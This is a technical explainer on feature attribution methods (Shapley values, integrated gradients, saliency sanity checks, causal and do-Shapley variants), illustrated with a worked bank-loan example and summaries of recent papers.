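Plain gradients use no baseline, so the model's behavior far from the input cannot distort them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to the input, a test based on the gradient can perfectly distinguish features that affect the output from those that barely do. Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail at this however small the changes are. For larger changes, the gradient is also unreliable. For example, the gradient of the bank's decision is zero for applicant B, even though a job would get B approved.

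Anyone who can run the model can also test it directly. Two runs, at $39,000 and $41,000, are enough to tell Model 1 from Model 2. To check whether a feature matters anywhere in a wider range, an analyst can run the model at random points in that range and see whether the output ever changes. If the model's slope has a known limit, any substantial change in output must cover some minimum width of the range. Each run therefore has some minimum chance of finding the change, and the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

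Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of an X-ray with a watermark in ten pixels. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in those pixels can change the model's output by more than 1%. If the model's slope is at most 1, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this works only for narrow questions. But computing Shapley values also takes many runs, and an analyst with a narrow question is probably better off using them to answer that question.

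### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem shows that any rule for interpreting attributions fails for some model in a large class, not that attributions are useless for every model. Extra knowledge can make that class smaller. For example, a lender who has forced the score to rise with income can rule out Model 2. The theorem does not apply to linear models like the bank's, because their attributions determine their slopes. It also covers only marginal Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but say it would need a different proof.

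A more basic defense is that dividing credit and predicting local behavior are different tasks. The 0.3 for income under Model 2 is correct because the applicant scores 0.3 more than someone with no income, and income is the only feature. A number that accounts for the whole difference from the baseline cannot also describe how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's income. This defense seems correct, but it rules out some of the most common uses of attributions. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a recourse method, which searches for such changes. An auditor also cannot conclude from a zero attribution that the model ignores a feature.

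### Saliency maps and randomized networks

A weaker requirement is that an explanation depend on the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for saliency maps, which display each pixel's attribution as an image. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests.

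Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones.

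Later work showed that passing or failing these tests meant less than it seemed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network and a random one might both respond to it, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. They designed tasks where part of the image is irrelevant to the label. In one, a photograph of an espresso appears next to one of a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

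Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does very well on the test that randomizes a model's weights, because two unrelated noise maps are never similar. They also find that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's processing intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its original structure. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients, reversing the 2018 ranking. A map that always stays the same when the model changes still can't explain the model, but how much a map changes is a poor way to rank methods.

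### Large scores for irrelevant features

Attributions can also conflict with the logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. For applicant A's approval, the job is relevant and the degree is irrelevant.

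*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which Shapley values get this backwards. The example has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. When x₁ comes first in the Shapley calculation, it raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. When it comes after x₂, it lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These contributions cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. The irrelevant x₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25.

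*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presented the first cases of this kind, found by searching through small functions with yes-or-no inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that for any number of features from four upward, an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value. Their four-feature example works like an alarm that sounds if it is switched on and exactly two of its three sensors fire. When the alarm is on and all three sensors fire, it stays silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is on, so the switch is irrelevant. But the switch gets a Shapley value of 0.17 and each sensor gets −0.12, because knowing that the alarm is on doubles the expected output.

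These proofs assume that all inputs are equally likely, and they show only that such functions exist. The lower bounds on their number amount to a tiny share of all possible functions, so they don't indicate how often trained models behave this way. The problem also occurs with features that aren't yes-or-no. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives further proofs, and Létoffé and colleagues describe cases where the inputs are continuous and the function's slope is limited.

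One objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that researchers have justified Shapley values as a measure of each feature's influence on a prediction, so a feature needed neither to keep nor to change the prediction should get zero. This is a fair criticism of how people describe the scores. It does not show that Shapley values break their own axioms, because the switch affects the expected output when some sensor readings are unknown.

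*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem entirely to the choice of value function. The proposed repair, which began with *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0; in the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3. But for the bank's decision, the repaired scores give the job 1 and the degree 0 for both applicants, so they no longer show that the job counted in A's favor and against B.

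They are also hard to compute. The tool nuSHAP estimates them by sampling, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes may fail on other inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's five top-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a simple flower dataset to about 0 on handwritten digits. The choice of value function therefore often changes which features rank highest, but low overlap doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

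A model can also use a feature that has no association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which do not predict the outcome themselves but help the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. An engineer would want to know that the model uses the noise sensor, but a scientist might wrongly conclude from its score that its reading is related to the outcome.

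### Accurate models that disagree

Even a perfect explanation of one model may not match the explanation of another that works about as well. The bank could replace its model with one that uses only the degree:

score = 0.17 + 0.66 × degree

These scores equal the repayment rates of people with and without a degree, so the new model is calibrated with respect to the degree. It makes the same decision as the old model for 90% of applicants. The new model gives applicant A a score of 0.83, with marginal Shapley values of 0.33 for the degree and 0 for the job. Under the old model, the values were 0 for the degree and 0.3 for the job. Both explanations are correct, and the one A receives depends on which model the bank happened to choose.

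*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different attributions. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on 24 datasets, then compared SHAP values for cases in which all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. The average was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census data, the tree-based model XGBoost tended to rank marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression favored education, sex and age. An audit for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about the same predictions,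 depending on the model.

A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

"Agreement" in this study means only that the models predicted the same class. One model can approve an applicant with a score of 0.51 and another with a score of 0.99, and the two may differ greatly on other applicants, so different attributions need not be surprising. The main comparison used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from differences between these algorithms.

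Thackshanaramana's strongest evidence comes from a test with identical training data. The attributions of XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But changing the seed probably had no effect, since XGBoost does no random sampling by default. The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence that models of the same type agree in general, and the neural networks in the table often did not.

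Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Their result concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They want a ranking to be

- faithful, so that it matches the order of importance in the model it describes;
- stable, so that retraining with a different random seed leaves it unchanged;
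- complete, so that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training sometimes produces a model that relies more on one feature and sometimes a model that relies more on another. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked this short proof with the proof checker Lean. When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. The same researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

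They solve this by averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to under 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. For applicant A, averaging the SHAP values from the job-only and degree-only models gives 0.165 for the degree and 0.15 for the job. By linearity, these figures are correct if the bank uses the average of the two models. If it uses only the original model, they attribute more than half of A's difference from the average prediction to the degree, which that model ignored. To convey its uncertainty about which model to choose, the bank could instead report a range of attributions or a posterior distribution over them.

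## Filling in missing features by averaging, conditioning or intervening

Even for one fixed model, applicant A's degree can get none, some or most of the credit, depending on how the analyst fills in the features missing from a set and on the orders in which features may be added.

### Three versions of the expected score

The expected score v(S) has three common versions, which differ only in where the missing features come from:

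- marginal: P(missing), their distribution in the population, regardless of the known features;
- conditional: P(missing | known), their distribution among cases that share the known values;
- causal: P(missing | do(known)), the distribution that would result if someone set the known features to those values.

For applicant A, only v(degree) changes between versions. It is 0.5 in the marginal version. In the conditional version, it is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, because 90% of people with a degree have a job. With this value, if the degree comes first, it adds 0.24 and the job adds the remaining 0.06. If the job comes first, it adds 0.3 and the degree adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.12 for the degree and 0.18 for the job.

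The causal version depends on why degrees and jobs go together. In the loan example, degrees lead to jobs, so if every applicant were given a degree, 90% would have a job, and v(degree) is again 0.74. Suppose instead that family wealth leads to both degrees and jobs, and that a degree doesn't affect whether someone gets a job. The bank's records could look the same, but giving every applicant a degree would leave the share with jobs at 50%. Then v(degree) is 0.5 and the degree's attribution is zero.

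| Version | v(nothing) | v(degree) | v(job) | v(both) | A: degree | A: job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Causal, degree leads to job | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Causal, common cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric, degree first | 0.5 | 0.74 | not used | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

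The conditional and causal versions agree in the original loan example only because the bank's model ignores the degree. They differ for the alternative model, which uses only the degree and has a score of 0.17 + 0.66 × degree. Knowing that A has a job makes a degree more likely, so the conditional version attributes about 0.13 to the job and about 0.20 to the degree. But giving someone a job does not give them a degree, so the causal version attributes 0 to the job and the full 0.33 to the degree.

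### Causes before effects

The last row of the table comes from averaging over fewer orders. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) proposes keeping only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and fills in missing features by conditioning. For applicant A, only one order remains, so the degree gets 0.24 and the job gets the 0.06 it adds once the degree is known.

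Leaving out some orders violates the symmetry axiom, but Frye and colleagues think symmetry is the wrong requirement when one feature determines another. The two features then carry the same information about the prediction, and symmetry gives them equal credit even if the analyst would rather credit the cause.

They tested this on census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, race and native country had to come before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features.

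Features can also be ordered with effects before causes, which gives a test for some kinds of discrimination. Suppose a university accepts that men and women apply to different departments, and that some departments are harder to get into. An auditor can put the department first and measure what gender adds once the department is known. If a lender may consider jobs but not degrees, the same test puts applicant A's job before the degree, and attributes 0.3 to the job and 0 to the degree.

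In medicine, the order can change how important genes look. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied a model of relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The model's C-index, which is roughly the chance of ranking two patients correctly, was 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Without any genetic data it still scored 0.731. This small drop may understate the importance of the genes, because they can influence the stage of the disease, and stage can stand in for them when they are missing.

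| Contribution to the C-index | Ordinary order | Genes before disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |

Fixing the order of the features can make their attributions jump suddenly. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present and 0 otherwise. The features are independent and each is present half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, even if the declared effect has zero strength. Causal Shapley values that average over all orders stay at 0.25 each.

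### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Adding a feature to the calculation changes the model's input for that feature, and it may also change the distribution of the features that are still missing. The direct effect is the change in the expected score from the new input alone. The indirect effect is the further change caused by the shift in the missing features' distribution.

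If A's degree comes first, its direct effect is 0 because the model doesn't use it. Its indirect effect is 0.24 because the chance of a job rises from 50% to 90%. If the degree comes second, the job is already fixed and both effects are 0. On average, the degree has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.12. The job's value of 0.18 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part because fixing the known features doesn't change the distribution of the missing ones.

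To show what each method picks up, Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures for a pair of features that produce identical records. Their model, like the bank's, uses only one of the two. With the loan numbers, the values for applicant A (degree, then job) are:

| Why the two features are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
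| Chain: degree leads to job | 0, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.06 |
| Fork: job leads to degree | 0, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0.30 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0.30 |
| Cycle: each affects the other | 0, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.18 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change because neither calculation uses the causal structure. The asymmetric conditional version handles the chain and the fork but cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from a cycle, so in the hidden-cause case it gives the degree credit for a job that the degree did not help cause.

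One real example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature and those predictions are low for October and high for December. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature and explain the two days in nearly the same way. Asymmetric Shapley values attribute them mostly to the season. Causal Shapley values attribute them to both temperature and season, and explain the two days differently.

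Similarly, in the loan example, an applicant with a degree but no job scores 0.2, the same as applicant B, who has neither. The marginal explanation gives both applicants 0 for the degree and −0.30 for the job. The causal explanation gives the applicant with a degree 0.12 for the degree and −0.42 for the job, and gives B −0.12 and −0.18. Lacking a job counts more against the applicant with a degree because the degree made a job likely.

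Heskes and colleagues prefer such explanations because psychological research suggests that people compare events with what is normal in the circumstances. This seems plausible for the bike rentals, but they did not test it on users and say that user studies are still needed.

### Changing the form or changing the applicant

Marginal Shapley values also have a causal justification, which is why software calls them "interventional". It rests on the distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between a person's true features and the model's inputs. If someone changes one box on an application form by hand, the other boxes keep their usual joint distribution. So for interventions on the inputs,

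E[score | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_missing)]

with the missing inputs drawn from the population. This is the marginal value function, and it requires no knowledge of how degrees lead to jobs.

Janzing and colleagues therefore consider conditional values a mistake. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, and the model returns the first and doesn't use the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional Shapley values give the unused feature half of that. They also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal values came much closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore show that the software works, but not which definition is better.

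Heskes and colleagues intervene on the applicant's actual features instead of the values entered on the form. They object that marginal values give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features, as a genetic marker might. Frye and colleagues likewise want explanations to reflect the causal structure of the data.

Both sides are right about the intervention they have in mind. The degree box has no effect on the bank's formula, so a value of 0 correctly describes how the formula uses it. But if degrees lead to jobs, A's degree helped A reach a score of 0.8, and a positive value reflects that. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal and marginal Shapley values are equal if hidden common causes explain all the correlations between features.

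Conditional values are harder to defend as causal explanations. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that with two features, the conditional values are the average of two asymmetric explanations, one for each possible causal direction between the features. For applicant A, assuming that the degree leads to the job gives 0.24 for degree and 0.06 for job. Assuming that the job leads to the degree gives 0 for degree and 0.30 for job. The averages are 0.12 for degree and 0.18 for job. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning turns every correlation into a pair of made-up causal effects and that nobody should use it when features are correlated.

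That follows if the values are supposed to describe causes. They can also describe information, meaning how much learning that A has a degree should change someone's estimate of A's score. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for computing conditional values, describes them in roughly this way. Under this interpretation, 0.12 is reasonable because a degree is evidence of a job.

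### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal values is that they require running the model on combinations of features that may not exist. Frye and colleagues give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband", and Rozenfeld gives the example of a driver's license held by someone under 16. The model has not been trained on such cases, so its output for them can be arbitrary.

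No combination in the loan data is impossible, but some are rare, and only 10% of job holders have no degree. When the marginal calculation fixes A's job and draws the degree from the population, it uses "job but no degree" half the time. Suppose the model gave those applicants 0.6 instead of 0.8. A's score would stay the same, but the degree's marginal value would rise from 0 to 0.055, while its conditional value would rise only from 0.12 to 0.135. The degree would deserve some marginal credit because the model would now use it, but the amount would depend heavily on a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

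Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, not as a flaw in the definition. The output for an impossible applicant may even be useful for testing how a program handles strange inputs, but it is hard to see why it should matter to an explanation of an ordinary decision.

Most users get marginal values because, according to Jullum and colleagues, almost all the popular packages compute only these. An older TreeSHAP option that follows the branches of the trees was meant to approximate conditional values, but they report that it is often severely biased. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent TreeSHAP releases use the marginal version by default. Marginal and conditional values are certain to agree only if the features are independent, so Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report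 which they computed.

### Choosing by the use of the explanation

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares marginal and conditional values on two tasks and argues that neither is better in general.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their population averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The test also changed only the model's inputs, so it does not show that real borrowers who followed the ranking would have been less likely to default.

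The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values improved when the team switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore give marginal values part of the advantage that conditional values have.

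Giving credit to unused features can also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional values still gave the index some credit because it correlates with features in the model. If a lender must not consider education, a marginal value of 0 for the degree shows only that the model does not use it directly, while a conditional value of 0.12 is a warning that the model may be using the job as a proxy for the degree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could raise the same warning.

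Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the choice between marginal, conditional and causal values depends on the decision the user has to make. Marginal values suit an audit of what a model has learned. Conditional values suit cases where unrealistic inputs would mislead and the causal structure is unknown. Causal values suit planning and scientific discovery, where people will act on the real world.

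Watson also lets the user choose the comparison group. The user specifies which features to hold fixed, how the others may vary, and a contrasting outcome, such as approval. Applicant B, for example, could ask to be compared only with approved applicants. They all have jobs and score 0.8, so the marginal values are 0 for the degree and −0.6 for the job. The job therefore accounts for the whole gap between B's score and theirs.

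To choose between possible groups, Watson uses decision theory:

1. The user lists the available actions, how good or bad each would be under each possible outcome, and some candidate groups.
2. For each group, the analyst computes Shapley values and updates the user's beliefs about the outcomes.
3. The user's best action then has some expected utility, and the analyst keeps the group for which this is highest.

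Watson calls the result rational Shapley values. The choice of comparison group matters for Ruth, an invented loan applicant whose predicted chance of success is 0.73 when the bank requires 0.74. The average in the dataset is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was rejected. Watson compared her with successful applicants who had a similar background. The size of her loan slightly raised her predicted chance (by 0.061 on the log-odds scale), while its duration, about twice the group's average, lowered it (by 0.115). Her age lowered it more, but she cannot change that. Asking for a shorter loan is therefore worth trying, although the bank would have to run the model on the new application to confirm that the change would be enough.

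Watson proves that rational Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy the four usual axioms plus a fifth, rationality, which requires that no other group would give the user a higher expected reward. The proof adds little to the definition, because it assumes that a group can fail this requirement only if the user has specified it wrongly.

A user who is free to choose the comparison group can search for one that gives a convenient answer. Watson replies that a group may turn out to be empty, that small groups give unstable estimates, and that people should state their choices openly. Only the last reply addresses a user who tries many large groups and reports one. The choice of group affected the results of Watson's own audit, which used a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The gap between Black and white defendants in the values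 for race was significantly larger when high-risk defendants were compared with lower-risk defendants of similar age than when they were compared with everyone. The comparison with similar-aged defendants may well be fairer, but a defender of the tool could choose another.

### Integrated gradients along a causal graph

Ordinary integrated gradients move every feature in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so they also miss indirect effects. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the path so that when a cause moves, its effects move with it. The method credits a feature's causes with the part of its movement that they predict, and credits the feature itself with the rest.

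In the loan example, the share of applicants with a job rises from 10% without a degree to 90% with one, so

predicted job = 0.1 + 0.8 × degree

For applicant A, with the population average (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, both features change by 0.5. The change in the degree accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the 0.5 change in the job, and the job itself accounts for the remaining 0.1. Multiplying by the model's slope of 0.6 gives 0.24 for the degree and 0.06 for the job, the same as the asymmetric Shapley values. This fits Michiels and colleagues' remark that their method concentrates credit on root causes. The attributions still add up to the difference from the baseline, but a feature the model ignores can receive credit.

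The main attraction of causal integrated gradients is speed. Their computation time grows at most with the square of the number of features, while the time for exact causal Shapley values grows exponentially. Heskes and colleagues' bike model had seven features, whereas Michiels and colleagues applied their method to thousands of genes.

They also tested it on simulated data where they could calculate how much setting one feature would change the model's expected output. For root causes, the method ranked the features almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The test favored the causal methods, because both received the true causal equations.

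Michiels and colleagues had no true graph for real cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, so they took one from a database of known interactions. Their method was better than ordinary integrated gradients at finding the regulators that respond to the signal, but worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most, which are often further downstream. Deleting or reversing arrows in the graph made the results worse, but adding false arrows did little harm. The team says the method is not meant for debugging a model.

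### What the analyst has to know

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | The model and a sample of cases |
| Conditional Shapley values | Also the distribution of the missing features given each set of known ones |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Also which features come before which, for at least some of them |
| Causal Shapley values | Also, for features with no known order, whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence links them |
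| Causal integrated gradients | The model's derivatives, a baseline, a causal graph without cycles, and a model that predicts each feature from its causes |
| Rational Shapley values | Whatever the chosen version needs, plus the user's options, preferences and beliefs |

Conditional distributions are hard to estimate because every set of known features needs its own. Jullum and colleagues' software can either model the distribution of the missing features and draw samples from it, or fit a regression that predicts the model's score from the known features alone. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes these estimates with networks pretrained on many tables of data. Any error in the estimates leads to an error in the credit assigned to features.

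To compute the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, the analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states what produces the correlations within each group. A complete causal graph is not needed. The software then fills in the missing features one group at a time. It conditions on the known features in the same group if the group's features influence each other, and ignores those known features if the correlations come from a hidden common cause. For the bike data, the analyst only had to state that the season comes before the weather, and which of the two explanations applies to the seasonal variables and to the weather variables.

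*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to learn the graph from the data, using an algorithm that infers arrows based on which features are independent of each other once others are known. Frye and colleagues warn that the performance of such methods varies a lot. In the loan example, such methods could not determine whether A's degree should get 0.12 or nothing, even with more records, because the records of degrees and jobs fit all four causal structures equally well.

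Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values for the cancer data because they could not say why the genes were correlated with features such as age. Asymmetric values let them use the one causal fact they were confident about, that genes come before disease stage. They warn that this choice also means the genes' 0.173 does not measure what the genes cause without further assumptions.

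## Attributing the real outcome instead of the model's score

All the attributions so far divide up the output of a model. An analyst who wants to know how much applicant A's degree and job contribute to repaying the loan can keep Shapley's formula and apply it to repayment itself. The value function becomes

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = x_S)]

where Y is the real outcome, 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. It is the expected outcome if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values and let the others follow from their usual causes. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, introduced the resulting do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues derive them as the only measure that satisfies a set of axioms for causal contributions.

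### What the degree and the job do for repayment

For applicant A, the true repayment formula gives:

- v(nothing) = 0.5, the average repayment rate;
- v(degree) = 0.15 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.83, because 90% of people given a degree would have a job;
- v(job) = 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60, because giving everyone a job would leave half of them without a degree;
- v(degree and job) = 0.85.

The degree adds 0.33 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its do-Shapley value is 0.29. The job adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is 0.06. The marginal Shapley values for the bank's model were nearly the opposite, at 0 for the degree and 0.30 for the job.

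Both answers are right. The bank's formula ignores the degree, so the degree did nothing for A's score directly. For actual repayment, the degree matters more than the job, because it raises the chance of repaying both by itself and by leading to jobs. An auditor checking the formula needs the first answer, and a government deciding whether to fund degrees needs the second. The totals also differ, since A's score is 0.30 above average and A's true chance of repaying is 0.35 above average.

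The effect of having a job instead of not having one is 0.2, which is the relevant number for planning a jobs program. The job's Shapley value is only 0.06 because the calculation compares A's job with what would happen if nobody intervened. Half the population has a job anyway, so setting the job first adds only 0.10. Among people with a degree, 90% have a job, so setting it after the degree adds only 0.02.

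The values also don't depend on whether A actually repaid. If A defaulted, the degree would still get 0.29. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. If the outcome equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, the noise can be treated as another player in the Shapley game, and its share is the actual outcome minus the expected one. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't fit this pattern, because the leftover would depend on the degree and the job. It would be 0.15 or −0.85 for applicant A and 0.85 or −0.15 for applicant B.

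Explaining what happened in a particular case generally requires a counterfactual value function. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) builds one for systems that take a series of actions to earn a reward. Its value is the reward the system actually earned minus the reward in a simulated rerun where default actions replace some of the real ones. The rerun keeps each remaining action if the situation still matches the recorded one, and otherwise draws a new action. The default actions serve as a baseline, so choosing different ones can change the attributions.

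### Getting the values from records

In the loan example, ordinary records are enough to compute all four values. For instance, v(degree) is simply the repayment rate of people with a degree, because nothing affects both the degree and repayment, while v(job) requires the adjustment formula. Parafita and colleagues state the general assumptions:

- the analyst knows the causal graph;
- every combination of feature values has a positive probability, which statisticians call positivity;
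- the graph and the distribution of the records together fix every v(S), so each one is identifiable.

Without positivity, the records may contain no one with the needed combination of features. If no one without a degree had a job, the bank couldn't learn how people without a degree would repay if they had a job, so it couldn't compute v(job) for applicant A.

Even when the assumptions hold, the original approach takes a lot of work because it derives a separate formula for each v(S) and trains models to estimate its terms. With 20 features, that could mean about a million formulas. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single SCM with the known graph. They model the variables with flexible functions, such as neural networks, and train the SCM until its simulated records have the same distribution as the real ones. To estimate v(S), they fix the features in S at the applicant's values,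 run the simulation many times and average the outcome.

If v(S) is identifiable, the learned functions don't have to be the true ones, because every SCM with the right graph and the right distribution of records gives the same answer. If it isn't, the simulation still returns a number, but it may be wrong. For example, the two SCMs discussed earlier share a graph and produce identical records, but setting the treatment gives a probability of 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other, and training could produce either SCM.

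In tests on simulated data where every SCM had the correct graph, SCMs that matched the distribution better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a linear SCM did poorly. Parafita and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to errors in the graph. It also lacks double robustness, a property of some causal estimators that keeps them accurate when one of their two component models is wrong.

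Many sets of features have the same value, so an algorithm can save computation by reusing it. In the chain degree → job → score, setting the degree makes no difference once the job is set, so v(job) and v(degree and job) were both 0.8 for the bank's score. Parafita and colleagues' algorithm removes such redundant features from each set and reuses values it has already computed. In one test on small graphs, it was about ten times as fast as computing every value afresh and twice as fast as reusing values without removing redundant features. With 100 features, it cut the time only from about 25 minutes to 21. It doesn't help when every feature affects the outcome directly, as the degree and the job both affect repayment.

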